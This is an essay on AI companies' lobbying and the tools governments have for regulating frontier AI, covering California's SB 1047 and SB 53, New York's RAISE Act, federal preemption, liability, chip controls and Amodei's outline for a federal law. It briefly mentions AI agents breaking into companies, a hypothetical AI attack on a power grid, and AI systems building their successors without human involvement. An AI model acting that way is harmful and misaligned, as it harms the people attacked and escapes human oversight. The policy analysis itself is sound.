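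One form of information capture, in which companies bury officials in technical material, seems weaker than critics feared. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. If companies were using this tactic, their comments should have cited the most sources. But at equal length, comments from universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as those from businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

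However, public comments are the channel most open to everyone else, and companies can make their case in private meetings instead. A comment can also persuade officials without citing anything. Tran and colleagues note that earlier research on other subjects found that businesses' comments had a disproportionate influence on final rules. They conclude only that comments alone give little support to the theory of information capture.

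Von Knebel points out that higher pay at AI firms draws specialists away from regulators, and it can also draw away outside evaluators. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and argues that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the people at the next desk will eventually apply to join them. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that some AI companies also hired people close to the Trump administration, and that Alphabet, Apple, Meta and Microsoft pledged money for the president's new White House ballroom.

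### Threats to leave or fall behind

A government may also regulate AI companies lightly because it fears they will leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, warning that it could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state.

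The threat to leave California was weaker than it sounded. SB 1047 would have applied to any company that offered a sufficiently large model in the state, so moving the head office to Texas would not have exempted it. The company would also have had to give up its Californian customers. Governments with smaller markets have more reason to worry, because a company loses little revenue by leaving them.

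Political leaders can fear falling behind China without anyone threatening them. Chatham House, a London think tank, observes that they often cite the race with China when they reject calls to slow down. Companies encourage this reasoning. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state AI laws and presented its proposals as a way to keep America ahead. But politicians have their own reasons to want a national lead, so companies may be repeating an argument that officials already believed.

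The digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than half in four years, reaching $175 million in 2025, according to Chatham House. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act with codes of conduct. The French start-up Mistral, whose advisers included a former French digital minister, had lobbied for lighter rules. The final Act kept binding duties for these models but reserved the heaviest for the most powerful ones. Mistral's role shows that local companies can influence a government more than richer foreign ones, because the government hopes they will become national champions.

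In July 2025, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to pause its AI Act for two years. The European Commission refused at once, but in November it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, by up to 16 months. The companies plausibly influenced this proposal, but that is unproven, and other factors may also explain it. The technical standards needed for compliance were late, and the Trump administration was pressing Europe to relax its technology laws. The proposed delay mainly concerned uses of AI rather than the development of frontier models.

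### Three state bills

The clearest evidence comes from bills that changed while companies were lobbying on them. The table lists the changes that mattered most.

| Bill | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024) | The state could seek penalties for unsafe practices before any harm; a new agency would oversee developers | Penalties mainly after serious harm; no new agency |
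| California's SB 53 (2025) | Independent audits of large developers | No required audits |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million; no release of models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million; no such ban on release |

Anthropic's influence on California's SB 1047 is well documented. In July 2024 it wrote to legislators that it would support the bill if they dropped the proposed new agency and sharply limited the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators made both changes in August, along with others. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, said he had accepted several of Anthropic's proposals, which he considered reasonable. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

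OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed SB 1047, as did many investors and several Democratic members of Congress from California. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported it. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost, although small models could also be dangerous, and he stressed that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

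The opponents got the result they wanted, but nobody can show that they caused it. Newsom may have agreed with their arguments or cared about the industry's future even without any lobbying. Economists used share prices to estimate the effect of lobbying on the Waxman-Markey bill, but they couldn't do the same for OpenAI's or Anthropic's lobbying because neither company was publicly traded in 2024.

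Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener used their report to write SB 53, which relied more on disclosure than SB 1047 had. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September 2025, shortly after legislators removed its audit requirement, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Companies had fought such audits elsewhere, so their opposition probably contributed to the removal, but the link is less direct than it was for SB 1047. The defeat of SB 1047 may therefore have weakened SB 53 more than any lobbying on SB 53 did.

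The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and companies and investors then urged Governor Kathy Hochul to reject or change it. She negotiated a new version modelled largely on California's law and signed the bill in December. Legislators kept some stricter provisions, such as a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Industry pressure probably helped reduce the fines in the bill. But Hochul had another reason to copy California, because companies and officials find one set of rules easier to handle than two.

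These changes all weakened the bills, although some may also have improved them. A regulator that can punish a company before anything goes wrong prevents more accidents, but it can also punish harmless choices. California and New York still passed the first American laws aimed at frontier AI safety despite the lobbying.

### The attempt to override the states

Many AI companies would rather have one federal law than 50 state ones. Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. A company can reasonably want to avoid conflicting rules, but preemption can also replace strong rules with weak ones or none.

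In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors had pushed for such a ban. Amodei opposed it publicly, as did many Republican governors and state officials from both parties. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

Republican leaders looked for another way to pass preemption that autumn but failed again (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states' broadband funding, though an order cannot repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal attempt at preemption since then (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President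 or Agency Can Erase State AI*).

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a compromise bill that would override state laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In November, Leading the Future was still campaigning for a national law.

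This record fits Olson's theory fairly well. SB 53 lost its audit requirement with little public attention, while the ten-year ban on state laws drew wide attention and failed in a nearly unanimous vote. The sixth premise therefore holds better for the details of laws than for whether legislatures can pass them.

### Is it capture to ask for rules?

Some AI companies ask governments to regulate them, and some critics distrust these requests. In October 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing a regulatory capture strategy based on scaring people and blamed it for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. James Andrew Lewis, a former diplomat, made a similar point, saying, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

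Other critics think the companies want rules that are too weak to matter. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere about the dangers but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic, since they would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He adds that the company can revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. Tran and colleagues cite research by Yew and Judge finding that technical claims about AI safety can steer officials towards voluntary standards that suit the companies.

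*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) casts doubt on the first accusation, because technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors in recent decades. Its greater concern is that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, could press a powerful AI regulator to protect them from competition by machines. Wei and colleagues question whether some of the people who make accusations of capture are sincere, citing companies and investors that would gain from having no rules.

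Each reading predicts different behaviour, so evidence can help to choose between them.

| If a company wants to | It should | Evidence on Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep out small rivals | Oppose exemptions for small developers | Against: it backed SB 53, which puts its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Get weak rules | Support bills only after legislators soften them, and favour weak federal preemption | Mixed: it asked for a softer SB 1047 but opposed the ten-year ban on state laws |
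| Make rivals copy its own practices | Support only rules that it already follows | Mostly for, until Amodei proposed a longer wait before using new models |
| Reduce the danger even at its own expense | Keep supporting a rule as it becomes more costly | Largely untested |

Amodei's proposal for a compulsory wait is the most informative evidence so far. The wait would be several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has promised on its own, so it is hard to explain the proposal as a demand for rules that wouldn't burden Anthropic. But a rule that slows every company equally would also help the leading company stay ahead, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic.

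A company's motives matter less if the rule is good. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs, and those limits still helped to save the ozone layer. Motives are more useful for predicting what a company will do once a bill reaches committee, when the public has stopped watching and a small change in wording can remove most of the cost of compliance. People can judge Anthropic's part in SB 1047 because its letters became public. They can't judge a company's part in a bill in Congress from the federal disclosure forms, which record that it lobbied on "AI safety" but not what it asked for.

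## What governments can do when firms are ahead

Most of the argument's premises explain why AI companies struggle to restrain themselves. They give a reason to want a government to step in, but they don't show that it would fail. In the worked example of two racing firms, a penalty of just over 20 was enough to make both careful. The government only had to find out which firms were going fast, which it could do without knowing how to build an AI model.

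Companies know more than officials and can weaken the rules, and both facts count against government action. How much the knowledge gap matters depends on the rule. Some AI rules only require officials to check a measurement, much as a restaurant inspector who cannot cook can still check the temperature of a fridge. Others require expert judgment, much as judging a cooking competition requires a trained palate.

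### Fines and licences

Governments can fine firms to make breaking a rule more expensive. Officials need little expertise to enforce a rule such as "publish your safety plan before you release a model", but they need a lot to enforce "release only safe models".

The fine also has to be large enough to deter violations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows up to $1 million per violation. Its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum fine for a violation is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest of them. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission has had the power to impose them since August 2026.

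Suppose a company with revenue of $50 billion could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a month of required tests. A $1 million fine would not deter it even if the company were certain to be caught. The European maximum fine, $1.5 billion, would deter it if the chance of being caught were above one in three.

A licence requires a company to get permission before it acts. The regulator has to decide whether the company's evidence is good enough, rather than catch violations afterwards, so its own expertise matters more than it does with other tools. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a licence to train or release a frontier model, though the European Commission can order a developer to withdraw one from the European market. China has required a security assessment before companies offer generative AI to the public since 2023, but much of the assessment concerns politically sensitive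 content.

In September 2026 a group of US senators negotiated a bill that would move towards licensing. A draft would let the federal government stop unsafe models, override state AI laws, and give AI companies a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Congress has not passed the bill.

### Reporting and audits

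Reporting rules narrow the knowledge gap between firms and government. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents, and send the state a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks they have found in their internal use of their models. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which lets the government learn, with little effort, things it would not know to ask about.

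New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but takes effect only in January 2027. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

No federal law gives American officials the same information. They rely on the voluntary testing framework and on agreements like those described in giga.law's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The federal government therefore has less right to information about frontier models than California does, even though it has authority over most of the leading companies.

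A government needs little expertise to collect companies' reports but more to read them critically. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that regulators can hire enough technical staff to match the industry or test its models independently. Legislators removed outside audits from SB 53, so California mostly receives what each company reports about itself.

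### Liability

A company that must pay for the harm it does to outsiders has less reason to ignore that harm. Liability also requires less of the government in advance, since a court judges harm after it has happened and doesn't have to predict it.

But liability may not deter a firm that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. In the worked example, a firm gained 20 by going fast and added a 10% chance of an accident that would cost the rest of the world 5,000. If the firm could pay only 150 in damages, its expected bill would be 15, which is less than its gain, so it would still go fast. Liability would deter it only if it could pay more than 200. Compulsory insurance, which Trout proposed, would help by putting an insurer's money at risk as well.

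Victims would also have to prove their case. A hospital that lost data in a cyberattack might have to show which model the attackers used, that the model made a difference to the attack, and that its developer had been careless.

In the United States, ordinary state law on negligence and defective products applies to AI companies, but courts have decided few cases on how it applies. The EU dropped its plan for a separate AI liability law in 2025. Its revised product liability rules, which treat software as a product, cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026.

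Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety regulations, and Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees. Both think liability is necessary but not sufficient.

### Chips and data centres

Officials can count chips, and Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the supply chain for advanced chips is even narrower than the one for nuclear technology. Each of the dual-use goods on the international control list for nuclear exports has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies.

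Belfield proposes that governments let a company accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if it follows safety rules. Auditors could check for secret training runs by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that responded late might be busy with an undeclared run. The auditor would learn that the chip was in use without seeing what it was computing.

This approach needs the least knowledge of AI, but it measures computing power rather than danger. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* notes that many legal thresholds missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from extra training after the main run. Belfield accepts that the plan would be much less useful if algorithms improved greatly or companies could spread training across many small sites.

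Current laws use computing power mainly to decide who must follow other rules. The EU's strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, and SB 53 applies from 10²⁶. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips but does not limit how American companies use them at home. The export controls also depend on political will. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a 25% cut for the US government.

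| Tool | What it changes | What officials must be able to judge | In force in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines | The cost of breaking a rule | Whether the company did what the rule requires | EU AI Act, SB 53 |
| Licences | Whether a company may go ahead | Whether a model is safe enough | None for frontier models in the US or EU |
| Reporting and audits | What the government knows | Whether a report is complete and honest | EU AI Act, SB 53; RAISE Act from January |
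| Liability | Who pays for harm | What caused the harm, and whether the company was careless | State law in the US; national and EU rules in Europe |
| Chip controls | Who can train large models | Where the chips are and whether they are in use | US export controls |

Judging whether a model is safe enough requires the most expertise and matters most for preventing a catastrophe. A government can do a great deal without making that judgment, but the tools that require less expertise either take effect only after harm has occurred or slow safe and unsafe models alike.

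### Amodei's outline for a federal law

Dario Amodei's requests to government grew during 2026. In June he wanted Trump's executive order to require testing, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By November he wanted a law that could stop a company from training a model at all. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five parts of his outline:

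1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier company admits embedded evaluators.
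4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement.
5. The law moderates how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei chose this method because companies have used AI to help build AI for years, in mundane tasks such as writing code to filter data. A law against all such help would ban ordinary work, so legislators have to choose a limit, and a date is easier to check than how much of the work is automated.

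Amodei had earlier suggested that the fifth principle could either limit the computing power that companies use to make AI more capable or block models that reach dangerous abilities without matching safeguards. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh thinks the testing and pacing principles together come close to requiring a licence to train models.

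Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project prefer limits on computing power. They support the government's power to block models, but they expect bitter disputes over its use because nobody can yet measure the risk well. Amodei's method gives companies a better incentive if officials can recognise a safe model, but a limit on computing power slows the race even if they can't.

In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) doubts that either method would be enough, since companies could easily game a limit on resources. He proposes preparing resource limits, safety tests and direct limits on the rate of progress, and using them in sequence.

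The best objection to Amodei's outline is that it would provide much less time than the extra year or two he hoped for in his September essay. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

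Even those figures assume that the wait applies to every small improvement. A law that covered only "significantly" more capable models might let a company advance in steps too small to trigger the wait. Amodei can reply that the agency could lengthen the wait and that the fifth principle would slow companies further, but he has not said by how much.

### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to stop the AI race rather than slow it. In September 2026 they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

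The case for banning superintelligent systems is that if such a system might kill everyone and no one knows how to make it safe, officials should not have to decide which one is safe enough. A ban would also protect careful companies from careless American rivals.

According to the Reason article, the definitions are too broad and would cover systems people already use. Legislators could rewrite them to fix that, and in November Casar prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would still need the distinction Amodei is trying to make.

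An American law would not bind other countries, which is the harder problem. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland and his colleagues give the best answer to this objection. They would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. The plan works only if China sees the pause as an invitation to negotiate rather than a chance to catch up.

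### Private regulators

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* is based on the belief that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. It proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to set standards and certify AI companies. Companies could choose whether to join. If a company joined and met its body's standards, people harmed by its customers' use of its models could not sue it for that harm.

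Private bodies that certify AI companies could pay staff better than a government agency and revise their standards faster. They could also pass safety information between companies that might break antitrust law by sharing it directly. They would certify the whole company, including its internal models and research practices, so a new kind of model would not escape the rules.

However, the bodies would compete for customers among the companies they are supposed to judge. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when they gave top ratings to mortgage investments whose sellers were paying them. The proposal includes government oversight and other safeguards to keep the bodies from lowering their standards to win customers, but a government that cannot judge AI models will also struggle to tell whether the bodies are certifying them properly.

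Voluntary membership is also a weakness when one careless company can cause a disaster, because that company may not join. The legal protection would attract companies that fear lawsuits, but reckless companies with little to lose fear them least.

### A joint project or nationalisation

Belfield proposes that the United States, its allies and leading companies eventually train frontier models together. They would start with a pilot project, expand it if it worked, and then absorb the remaining private efforts. Belfield expects such a project to be more legitimate and secure than one run by a single company or country. The participants would also share the cost, which could reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030.

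A joint project would end the race between companies within the alliance, but it could worsen the race with countries outside it. Belfield's plan leaves agreements with adversaries until the last stage, after the allies have combined their money, chips and researchers. Chinese leaders might see the project as an attempt to make an American lead permanent, as Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan.

Nationalisation would give one government direct control over its companies. It could order them to share safety research or stop training, without a waiver from antitrust law, and they would no longer have shareholders to satisfy. Buying just OpenAI and Anthropic at their reported valuations would cost about half of what the US government spends in a year. Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking investment in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and that leaked plans for Anthropic's share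 sale pointed to more than $2 trillion. The US Constitution requires fair compensation for property the government takes, and in 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's approval.

A government might accept that in a war or after a disaster. The more serious objection is what it would do with the companies. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon used its power to remove a safety restriction. If it had owned the company, it would not have needed to ask, and no court case would have made the disagreement public. Nationalisation removes the profit motive, but it gives whoever runs the government control of the most powerful AI and leaves fewer people able to refuse an order.

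Leicht thinks slower progress could make such a takeover less likely. If AI advances so fast that it frightens politicians, they may shut down a laboratory or seize control of the industry. Companies that want to stay independent therefore have a selfish reason to accept a limit on how fast they develop AI.

### When governments race too

All of these proposals assume that a government wants to restrain its companies, but a government competing with others may want them to go faster. A country that slows its companies alone may lose business or military power to a country that doesn't. Companies face the same problem, but governments have no higher authority that can fine them.

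According to Wilkinson and her co-authors, the United States prefers to shield its AI industry from regulation, and if it changes its mind it can regulate at home without a treaty. They write that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods, and that smaller countries hesitate to regulate firmly because they worry about losing access to the best AI. Britain's government promised an AI law and then concentrated on attracting American investment.

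How much this competition constrains the United States depends on its lead. If American companies were nine months ahead of Chinese ones, Congress could impose a 60-day wait, which Gould and Bostock think would set them back about four months, without losing the lead. A two-year slowdown would lose it unless China slowed down too.

Amodei would extend the American lead over China by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, stopping Chinese companies from renting American data centres, and protecting model weights from theft. He would also crack down on distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Lifland and his colleagues think that making superintelligence safe could take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has, so they think an agreement with China is probably unavoidable. Leicht expects Congress to act either way, because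 politicians have begun to find "but China" a weaker excuse for inaction.

### Contacts between Washington and Beijing

Trump hosted a state visit from China in September 2026. Amodei writes that the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage more cooperation, and he welcomes both. Neither government has agreed to limit what its companies build.

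A hotline between the United States and China would require much less than the inspections China rejects. If an AI agent from one country attacked a power grid in the other, officials could call to explain that it was an accident before anyone retaliated. But a hotline helps only if both sides answer it, and after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

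The most famous precedent, the hotline between the United States and the Soviet Union, is more encouraging. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and reached the partial test ban the following month. The hotline didn't produce the treaty, but both came from leaders who had recently seen how easily they might start a war by mistake.

Any deeper agreement would need domestic law as well. An American president cannot promise China that OpenAI and Google will slow down unless a statute lets the government make them. Data-centre reports and evaluators inside companies could later help each country show the other that it was keeping its word. Domestic regulation and international agreement can therefore support each other, though politicians often treat foreign competition as a reason to pursue neither.

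### Would putting governments in charge help?

The model of an AI race by Armstrong and his colleagues offers a way to test the claim. In its simplest version, *n* teams with enmity *e* choose a safety level of µ/(*en*), where µ is the importance of skill. If µ is 1 and five companies have an enmity of 0.4, they choose a safety level of 1/(0.4 × 5), or 0.5, so the race ends in disaster half the time.

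Suppose two governments take over the five companies. If their enmity is also 0.4, they choose complete safety, because 1/(0.4 × 2) is more than 1. But if each government considers the other's victory as bad as a disaster, enmity is 1, the safety level is 1/(1 × 2), and the chance of disaster is 50%, the same as with the five companies. Replacing five companies with two states makes this race safer only if the states' enmity is less than two and a half times the companies'.

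That condition may well not hold. Sam Altman would lose money and prestige if Anthropic won, but many American and Chinese officials fear that losing to the other country would threaten their own country's independence. Secrecy could also grow, making it harder for either side to see that the other was being careful.

A government that controls a technology may still race to develop it, as the United States did with the hydrogen bomb. In October 1949 the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against rushing to build the bomb, and some of them called it a potential weapon of genocide. The US government owned the laboratories and could have held back with a single decision. But in January 1950 President Truman ordered the work to continue, largely because the Soviet Union might build the bomb first.

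Government control would still make an agreement easier to carry out, as it did for the nuclear treaties, but it would not make leaders more willing to cooperate.

### Waiting for a crisis

Wilkinson and her co-authors argue that it may take a crisis to change what governments want. In normal times, anyone who would lose from a new rule can block it. A disaster makes inaction look worse, concentrates authority and makes vetoes harder to defend. They point to the Chernobyl accident of 1986, which led to nuclear safety agreements that Cold War tensions had blocked, and to the stricter banking rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08.

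Some researchers argue that an AI crisis would give governments an opportunity to act, though they do not want one and warn that the opportunity would close quickly. They found that governments respond better when institutions and experts are already in place, so they recommend drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on "red lines", giving AI security institutes formal powers to act in an emergency, and preparing technical tools for shutting models down.

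The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a study that starts with crises people remember tends to miss the disasters that changed nothing. The paper examines the financial crisis, the 2017 WannaCry cyberattack and the COVID-19 pandemic in detail. The pandemic was one of the worst crises in a century, yet the paper treats the disjointed global response as a warning. Even Chernobyl led to less than the summary suggests. Within five months, governments had agreed to notify one another of nuclear accidents, an arrangement that resembles the new AI hotline, but a treaty on reactor safety took until 1994 and has no penalties.

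In the summer of 2026, after AI agents had broken into several companies, senators from both parties pushed for a law. By 15 September, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Two weeks later, the wider Senate talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, a Republican objection blocked an AI safety bill from Senator Mark Warner (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The immediate federal response was the White House accord, which no court can enforce.

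The incidents may still have a delayed effect. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, said AI would be a top priority. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that some Republicans might now cooperate. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects Trump to veto any regulation, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

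A bigger crisis could overcome that resistance, but it could also push governments the wrong way. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Americans saw it as an emergency and spent more on missiles and rockets. A country that suffered an AI attack might likewise conclude that it needed more powerful AI, especially if it blamed a rival. Politicians in a hurry may also choose the blunt measures that Leicht fears. And people can learn from a crisis only if they survive it, as the industries that learned from their accidents did.

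Most of the preparations that Wilkinson and her co-authors recommend would be useful even without a crisis. An institute with the staff and legal power to stop a dangerous model in an emergency could also inspect models in normal times.
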